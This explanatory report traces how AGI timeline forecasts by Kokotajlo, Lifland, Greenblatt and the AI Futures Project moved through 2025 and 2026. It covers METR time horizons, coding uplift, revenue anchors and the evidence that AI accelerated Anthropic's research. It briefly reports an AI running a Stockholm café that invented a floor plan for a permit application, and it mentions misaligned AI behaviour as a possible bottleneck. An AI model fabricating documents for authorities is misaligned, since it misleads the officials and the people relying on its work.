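In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. That figure lies between the 1.3x and 1.7x that Greenblatt's formula gives for his own labour estimate and Kwa's. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks reality is behind the scenario on this measure, partly because it has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

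METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI progress itself had roughly doubled. If AI alone had caused the doubling, Greenblatt's formula would imply a labour speedup of about 5x, more than any estimate in the table. However, METR didn't attribute all of the increase to AI.

### What a higher measurement would change

Greenblatt also described how he would revise his forecasts if he came to believe that Anthropic's labour speedup was 4x. His median for an Automated Coder (AC) would move from about four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers from five years away to 2.5. He would make these changes mainly because he would conclude that AI was already much closer to these milestones than he had thought. Almost none of the revision would come from expecting faster progress from then on.

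A measurement of uplift can therefore affect a forecast in two ways. It changes the growth rate, though diminishing returns and scarce computation limit this effect. It also changes the estimate of how much of the gap remains, and neither constraint limits that effect. A forecaster who attributes an earlier date to higher uplift should say how much of the shift comes from each.

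## Evidence from 2025 cited for later dates

During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to about 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. Both used AGI to mean roughly top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Their colleague Jurkovic also shifted to later dates that year, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians and gave reasons for most of the changes.

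| Forecaster | Month in 2025 | AGI median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January | 2027 | No change since 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | February | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| Kokotajlo | August | End of 2029 | Greenblatt's analysis |
| Kokotajlo | November | About 2030 | Slower progress than in the AI 2027 scenario |
| Lifland | April | 2031 | The AI 2027 timelines model, adjusted later by judgement |
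| Lifland | July | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and METR's developer trial |
| Lifland | November | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

Kokotajlo had many reasons for adding a year in February, but the main one was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which raises the requirement by counting the work that remains after AI masters RE-Bench. He said he probably found the argument convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. A slowdown in pretraining affects a different input by lowering the growth rate, so the added year could be due to either input, and he didn't say how much of it to attribute to each.

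His November reason is hard to assess because his AGI median was already 2028 when the group published the faster AI 2027 scenario. He should have expected the world to fall behind the scenario, so only a larger lag than he expected would be a reason to move his median later.

In the scenario, AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in Python code) and 65% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) by mid-2025. The best actual scores that August were lower, at about 75% and 60%. By the end of the year they had risen to 80.9% and 72.6%, which was above the scenario's mid-2025 level on OSWorld but still below it on SWE-bench Verified.

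Kokotajlo's estimate may not have changed in November. The AI Futures Project plots a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so "around 2030" appears half a year later than "end of 2029", although he could have meant nearly the same date by both.

Lifland's reasons are mostly about modelling. The corrections to the April 2025 model eventually made the forecast from one of its two variants 27 months later. That is more than his two-year revision in July, though it was for an easier milestone. His November revision followed from a new model. The only new observation he named was METR's trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI, and he didn't say how much of the July revision it accounted for. If the corrections account for most of that revision, nearly all of his four-year shift came from better modelling.

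### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Kokotajlo made his largest revision of the year in August, moving his median a year and a half later after a conversation with Greenblatt about what AI progress in 2025 implied. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress in agentic software engineering, where an AI works through a programming task by itself, running its code and fixing what fails. OpenAI's o3 had just made large gains with reinforcement learning. Companies were still using little compute for that method, so they had room to scale it up quickly, and perhaps they hadn't tried hard to use it for agentic work. Larger pretraining runs might also succeed once companies fixed whatever had spoiled some earlier ones. If all this was right, Greenblatt thought AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025.

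METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt had predicted 2 hours 45 minutes and said that anything above about six hours would be a large jump. METR had measured 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which came out about four months earlier, so the increase implies a doubling time of about 210 days, matching the historical average. But Greenblatt had warned that a difference of an hour was hard to measure, and a result of three hours would have implied a doubling time of only about four months.

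From the start of 2025 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical pace. He assumed a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes 80% of the time, so reaching one working month (167 hours) at the same reliability requires 8.6 doublings of task length.

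| Doubling time | Wait from August 2025 | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 96 days | 2.3 years | End of 2027 |
| 135 days, the pace of 2025 | 3.2 years | October 2028 |
| 170 days, Greenblatt's assumption | 4.0 years | August 2029 |
| 210 days, the historical pace | 5.0 years | August 2030 |

A forecaster who decided that o3 was a one-time jump rather than a sign of faster growth would lengthen the doubling time from 135 days to 210, which would move this date 1.8 years later. A one-time jump raises the current horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

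Greenblatt expected AI research to start speeding up substantially once AI could do roughly one-month tasks. His median for full automation of research engineering was about two years after that. He thought automating the rest of AI research might take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these intervals to August 2029 puts full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

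His probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. Of the ten percentage points he removed from the years before 2029, about five moved to 2029–2032 and five to later years. The near-term forecast changed more because it had depended on very fast progress. He now gave only about a 25% chance that AI would manage one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he expected the remaining steps to take a while even if it did.

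The longer-term forecast barely changed because some evidence from 2025 also pointed to earlier dates. Progress at or above the usual pace made it less likely that AI progress had levelled off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt thought someone could reasonably raise the 2033 probability for this reason, but he gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress.

The size of his revision depends on which of his baselines one uses. In the post about GPT-5, he gave his median at the start of 2025 as the start of 2033. Elsewhere he put that earlier median at about January 2032 and his new one at about January 2034, a move of two years, and admitted that he had partly reconstructed the starting figures. He also gave a new median of January 2032 for a lower milestone, AI that speeds up research as much as making every employee ten times as fast would. That date matches the earlier median of about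 January 2032 for the higher milestone, so a reader who confused the two milestones could conclude that he hadn't moved.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that GPT-5 had prompted him to write, but that he based most of his revision on other evidence from 2025.

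Kokotajlo accepted the direction of the argument but still expected AGI several years before Greenblatt expected fully automated AI research. Greenblatt identified two main disagreements. The first was over the chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before AI reached one-month tasks. Kokotajlo put it at about 35%, and Greenblatt at 10% to 15%. Greenblatt argued that the data still fitted an exponential well. He also thought that the skills people use for tasks of several months carry over to tasks of several years, but that those they use for a day's or a week's work don't carry over to tasks of several months. The second disagreement was over how much work would remain between one-month benchmark tasks and automated research engineering. Neither could settle these disagreements with one more measurement of the horizon, so the same 2025 evidence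 left them with quite different medians.

Later measurements soon put the doubling time at about four months instead of the assumed 170 days, which brings one-month tasks forward from August 2029 to mid-2028. In a 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly above his estimate at the start of 2025.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

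In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. For years this was the main way to turn more compute into better AI, but by 2025 it seemed to give weaker returns. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggested that OpenAI expected more from spending on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

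Weaker returns mean that the same growth in training compute produces less growth in ability. How far this should move a forecast is less clear. In one online discussion, a participant argued that anyone who had expected AGI soon because of pretraining should now expect it much later. Another answered that pretraining only has to keep improving until its models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into automated researchers, and that each larger model brings AI closer to that point.

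Reinforcement learning also appeared to have limits. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), explained why it uses so much compute. The model makes many attempts at a hard problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages, yet the model learns only whether the answer was right, not which step went wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, estimated that a model might learn as little as a millionth as much per unit of compute from this kind of training as from pretraining. Companies could make large gains while scaling it up from almost nothing, but they didn't have enough chips to scale it up another thousandfold.

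Wiblin also reported that more than two thirds of the gains in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was practical, but increasing it to 10 or 100 minutes for everyday use would take more chips than existed. In his January account, AI agents in some cases cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. If his account is right, the gains of 2025 were largely a one-time improvement and a poor guide to 2026.

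Six months later, Wiblin withdrew much of the argument about cost in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Redwood Research had examined METR's tasks and found that AI did them for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had stayed roughly constant as the tasks got longer. The models were thinking for longer mostly because METR was giving them bigger tasks, which also take people longer. This is one analysis of one set of tasks, but Wiblin no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold AI back much in the next few years.

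The evidence also went against the idea that pretraining had stalled. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Wiblin thought the most likely explanation was a new and much larger pretraining run, perhaps with five times as many parameters as Anthropic's earlier Opus models, though that figure is only a rumour. Over the next two months, progress seemed to return to its earlier pace. A larger pretraining run can therefore still bring progress forward by about three months, but these observations don't show that the growth rate is permanently higher.

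The gains from reinforcement learning didn't run out as soon as forecasters had feared either. Programmers began to trust AI with substantial projects after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Wiblin knew of no better explanation for its success than more scaling and more reinforcement learning. The chip shortage may still matter later, because AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's supply after about 2030.

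In the summer of 2025, one reader of Greenblatt's predictions warned that a missing result might just be late. For example, it was reasonable in 2020 to expect companies to turn language models into popular chatbots. They hadn't by mid-2022, and some people began to wonder whether the models had reached a limit, but ChatGPT came out that November.

### Generalization and learning on the job

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many people in the industry had hoped that reasoning skills learned there would carry over to messier work. They had some reason to, since training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to all kinds of requests. In 2025 the reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company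 told Wiblin that this had moved his timeline later, because it ruled out one route to sudden, rapid progress.

AI systems were also weak at continual learning, the ability to build up knowledge and skill from experience. A new employee gets much better in the first few months as they learn what works, while an AI system soon stops improving at the job. Some people considered this weakness the main obstacle to more useful AI, and they saw little progress on it in 2025.

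If skills don't transfer and the AI can't learn on the job, it needs a higher benchmark score or a longer time horizon before a company can hand it real work. The forecast date then moves later even if the growth rate stays the same. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, these weaknesses would lengthen the gaps after RE-Bench.

Coding agents became useful without continual learning. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning in those two months that could explain the change.

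However, the evidence from 2026 doesn't refute the concern about messy work. Anthropic had trained its models specifically to work autonomously, so their success at it doesn't show that skills transfer from mathematics. In an experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI managed a café in Stockholm. It hired staff and arranged an electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and sometimes forgot to order food. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from a month's work in fields such as product management, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. These mid-2026 results are still better than those of earlier AI systems. Wiblin knew of no measurement comparing how fast AI was improving at clean and messy tasks.

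### How forecasts for 2025 scored

If AI had progressed more slowly than people with early timelines expected, they would have a good reason to move their timelines later. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, can be used to check whether it did. The survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and Cotra's predictions ranked third.

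The starting benchmark scores in the table include o3's results. The last column is the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent predicted.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing Python code) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
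| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

Progress matched or beat the median forecast on everything except SWE-bench Verified. This fits Greenblatt's account, since he had hoped for the fastest progress in software engineering. But some of the shortfall may come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 of its problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions.

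The other scores have weaknesses too. The RE-Bench result covers five of its seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year. Some respondents answered before seeing o3's scores. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Revenue was the largest surprise. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The predicted $16 billion would have been 2.5 times that, but revenue grew 4.8-fold to $30.4 billion. At the predicted pace, the three companies would have needed about eight more months to reach that level. Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

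The reasons forecasters gave in 2025 for later dates did not include this surprise. Whether it should have moved a forecaster's dates earlier depends on how much they think revenue shows about AI's ability to do real work. Wiblin took it as evidence of real usefulness. The AI Futures Project did not add revenue to its model until August 2026.

The benchmarks gave someone who had made the median predictions no reason to lower the growth rate. That person could still move their date later by deciding that good benchmark scores mean less than they had thought, which raises the requirement. Epoch AI described a similar disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They differ greatly on how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI, so they can agree about the scores and still give very different dates.

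In the survey, too, a year of benchmark results did little to show which respondents had the better timeline. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress, but their benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, by a margin well within what chance could produce.

Greenblatt had put the chance of very fast progress higher than the survey's median, so his revision is consistent with these results. Others may have been responding more to a change in mood than to new evidence. GPT-5 disappointed many people, but it was in line with the faster trend that the Epoch Capabilities Index had followed since 2024.

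### The Metaculus median

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for a general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Wiblin considered this 28-month shift a fair reflection of the mood in the AI industry. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general AI", an easier milestone whose median was January 2027 at one point. People sometimes cite that date as if it were for human-level AI. Comparing it with November 2033 would overstate the revision by several years, because the two dates are for different milestones.

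The website publishes the forecasters' combined probabilities but no model behind them, so no one can rerun the forecast with the old growth rate or the old requirement. The methods for dividing a shift among inputs therefore don't apply. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that the median can also move when different people take part, even if nobody changes their mind. Part of the shift may also come from a year passing without AGI. If forecasters had given 4% to AGI arriving in 2025 and 6% to each year around the median, ruling out 2025 would by itself move the median about four months later.

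Wiblin's list of technical disappointments plausibly explains the rest, but the dates alone can't confirm that. He wasn't sure of it himself, noting that AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and had found something else to scale up each time.

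## The revisions of 2026 toward earlier dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026. The April and August revisions were to their dates for an Automated Coder (AC).

| Median date for an AC | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

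The first row uses the starting dates that the AI Futures Project gave in April. Lifland had published a date of mid-2032 in December, so his April revision was between one and a half and two years, depending on which starting date is right.

### Faster doublings and a lower requirement

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four changed inputs. The group switched to Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised set of tasks, and added results for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

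A simple exponential roughly shows how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 70 minutes with 80% reliability. At 2,000 working hours a year, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings above that, and a one-year horizon is 10.7.

| Months until an AC | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doublings | 67.8 | 59.1 |
| 4-month doublings | 49.3 | 43.0 |

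The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which makes the forecast 8.7 months earlier at the old pace of doubling or 6.3 months earlier at the new one. The faster pace makes the forecast 18.5 months earlier with the old requirement or 16.1 months earlier with the new one, so it accounts for most of the 24.8-month total whichever change is applied first.

Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months, partly because the AI Futures Model doesn't keep the doubling time constant. On a superexponential trend, the last doublings before an AC are short, so removing them shortens the wait only slightly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the group's 2025 model, the wait falls from 40 months to 27. The faster pace accounts for 10 or 11 of those 13 months, and the lower requirement for 2 or 3. Kokotajlo's shift lies between this 13-month total and the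 total for a constant doubling time.

The calculation also starts both forecasts from Opus 4.6, although the December forecast came before its release. If the model did better than Kokotajlo had expected, the surprise adds to the shift. Whether it did depends on the horizon used. METR's 80% horizon rose from 55 minutes for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a doubling time of about 5.5 months. The 50% horizon rose from 6.6 to 12 hours, a doubling time of a little over two months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the group states its requirement in terms of the 80% horizon, which was roughly where the old doubling time would have put it.

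Lifland's revision also suggests that the doubling time mattered most. The group reported no change to his requirement, yet his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's. If he still required 125 years, he had 17.7 doublings to go, and shortening each by a month would bring the date forward by about 18 months on an exponential trend and by less on a superexponential one.

The forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so they still expected about the same amount of time between an AC and TED-AI.

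Some of the evidence the group cited in April was not an input to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers the group respected at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The group told a reader that it adjusts its forecasts fairly strongly in response to how impressive new models seem and only slightly in response to such opinions.

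### Revisions and noise in METR's measurements

Time Horizon 1.1 added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, it gives an 80% horizon of 41 minutes, compared with 32 on the old tasks. The difference is about a third of a doubling, or two months of progress at the old pace.

The new tasks had a larger effect on the estimated trend. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth under the new version at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's first report had suggested a similar pace since 2024, but from only six data points.

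In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, which delays a forecast that starts from the latest model by 1.3 months if doublings take four months. The cut also makes the recent trend slightly less steep. If the trend covers two years at four months per doubling, lowering its endpoint by 20% lengthens the doubling time to 4.2 months, which delays Kokotajlo's date by another 2.4 months. The correction therefore delays his date by less than four months in total, while his faster doubling time moves it 16 to 18 months earlier.

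The effect on the AI Futures Model was probably even smaller. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12, but its 80% horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes.

Sampling error matters more than the correction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 15 months at four months per doubling. METR has few very long tasks, it often has to guess how long they would take a person, and the best models can already do most of the tasks in the set.

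Cotra revised her expectations anyway. In January, her median prediction for the end of 2026 was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so her median implied a doubling time of nearly six months. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

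### Coding uplift as an anchor

By August, the forecasters wanted an alternative to the time horizon because both its required level and the shape of its trend were so uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue as other "anchors", their term for ways to set the requirement.

They illustrated the uplift method with a simple model that has three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates the amount above 1:

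months to an AC = log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)] × doubling time in months

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Current uplift | Required uplift | Doubling time | Wait | AC |
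|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The figures of 1.04x and 1.2x come from METR's follow-up trial, and 4x comes from Anthropic's poll of its staff. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of about 32x at the AC. Kokotajlo used a lower number because the full model doesn't account for the use of AI for tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

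Changing the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, far less than the uncertainty about the required time horizon. This is the main reason the group gave uplift the most weight. It also expected uplift to follow an exponential more closely than the time horizon does. But some of the uncertainty is now about the starting level of uplift, since replacing 1.04x with 4x brings the date forward by 31 months. The group acknowledged that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift.

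The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, so the AI Futures Project instead used the later date when a model that good would have been expected on trend. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

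Kokotajlo argued that exaggeration by Anthropic's staff doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has increased a lot. This is true if people exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor each time. But the surveys also covered different people and summarized their answers differently. The first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean.

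In the full model, the path of coding uplift depends on three things: the uplift today, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of ability at which AI can do all of them. The time horizon and revenue anchors set that level directly. The uplift anchor instead sets how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the level of ability at which an AC arrives. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first but speeds up near the AC, when few tasks remain for people.

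### Revenue as an anchor

The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first gets an AC, and the model calculates when AI will reach the corresponding score. Relating revenue to the index instead of the calendar allows for slower growth in computing or faster progress from automated research.

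The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the past relationship implied that revenue would keep growing tenfold each year. The group expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At a constant rate, revenue takes 12 months to grow another tenfold if it grows 10-fold a year, 14 months at 7-fold and 17 months at 5-fold. If a forecaster's guess about the revenue needed is ten times too low, the forecast date is at least a year too early.

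*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows why the growth rate is hard to choose. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. Todd's main question was whether Anthropic could keep growing 10-fold a year once it had most of the revenue.

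Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. A company can use more of its computing power to serve customers, or charge them more for it. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for these effects when choosing its numbers, but had no separate inputs for them.

### Why the August medians moved so little

In August, Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. These shifts are small given that the model had two new methods of setting its main requirement, and the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter.

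The main explanation is that all three anchors gave similar dates. Each forecaster runs the model separately with each anchor and combines the results in a weighted mixture. The median of the mixture must lie between the earliest and latest of the separate medians. Before the earliest one, the probability that the AC has arrived is below 50% under every anchor, so any weighted average is too, and the same reasoning applies in reverse after the latest. When the three medians are close together, even a large change in the weights barely moves the combined median.

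The anchors also share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of computing, staff and AI's help with research. Replacing the time horizon with uplift changes the estimate of how much progress an AC requires, but not most of the inputs that determine how fast that progress happens. Kokotajlo was struck by the anchors' agreement and became slightly more confident, but methods can agree because they share assumptions and a forecaster.

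Some of the other changes probably offset each other. The group corrected its overestimate of the human-only pace of progress, which had made its dates too early. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following the AI 2027 scenario. The group now thought the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in April. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Part of the apparent increase may come from a change in what was graded, because the group had dropped the old predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing in late 2025.

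Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029. His model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the two figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might become the bottleneck even if its technical skills kept improving.

The new evidence did little to settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose medians were about two years apart in April and 26 months apart in August. Lifland told a reader that he found this somewhat concerning. His distribution also remained very wide. He gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The 10% date had hardly changed since December, though his median had moved about two and a half years earlier.

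### Training runs and a slower takeoff

The August update also changed the simulation of what happens after an AC arrives. In the earlier version, a better algorithm immediately made the leading AI more capable, but in practice a company has to train a new model before it can benefit. The group added these training runs, which made takeoff, the period of rapid progress after the AC, somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

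The delay matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. Four doublings then take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 months. If each doubling also needs a two-month training run before it can speed up research, the four take 23 months, and no later doubling can take less than two months. The delay barely changes the date of the AC because doublings still take many months before then.

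Lifland and Kokotajlo again used their judgement to shorten the takeoff. Lifland did so mainly to account for automated hardware research and the wider economy, as he had in December. Halstead randomly capped many of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years for the same reason. He also gave the shortest takeoffs a 25% chance of lasting at least six months, in case research has slow steps that the model omits. These changes affect the date of TED-AI, so comparing only AC medians would miss them.

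### The November revision

In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts less than three months after their last update. They now focused on when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters all now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

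The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

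Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Zvi points out that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the usual pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7x before METR included the newer internal models. Those models continued the faster trend, which made a lasting increase in the growth rate more likely.

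The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x is 0.72, which gives a speedup of about 1.7x. Kokotajlo's August model had given a probability of less than 4% to a speedup that large by November.

The group then used several methods to date an SAR.

| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
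| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the model's equations and input distributions but discards every simulation that does not match the new observation. In the remaining simulations, AI is better at choosing experiments than the group had expected, typically about as good as a median human researcher by September 2026. If the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2x in May, the date is later, because uplift in those runs has been growing less steeply.

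Filtering updates all the inputs at once, so it doesn't show which one was wrong. It also relies on a small set of simulations that the forecasters had considered unlikely. If an equation is wrong, those simulations may match November's speedup for the wrong reason and give a poor forecast for 2027. The group considered several explanations for its error, including new parameters and changes to the model, but reached no strong conclusion.

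The simple uplift model gives a rough estimate of how far the surprise alone moved the forecast. By Greenblatt's formula, making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast requires a labour speedup of about 3.7x. Kokotajlo's August inputs implied a coding uplift of 2.5x by November. Growing from 2.5x to 3.7x would have taken about four months, so the higher level brings an AC about four months closer. This is probably an underestimate, because coding uplift is usually larger than the speedup of research labour as a whole. Even so, it suggests that much of the revision came from expecting faster growth as well as from a higher starting level.

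### Doubts about the November evidence

If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3x, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1.24x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi. A forecast based only on the central estimate of 1.7x is therefore more certain, and probably earlier, than METR's evidence justifies.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's caveats. The benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If the normal pace is 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x. METR also noted that its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds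 up progress further.

Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

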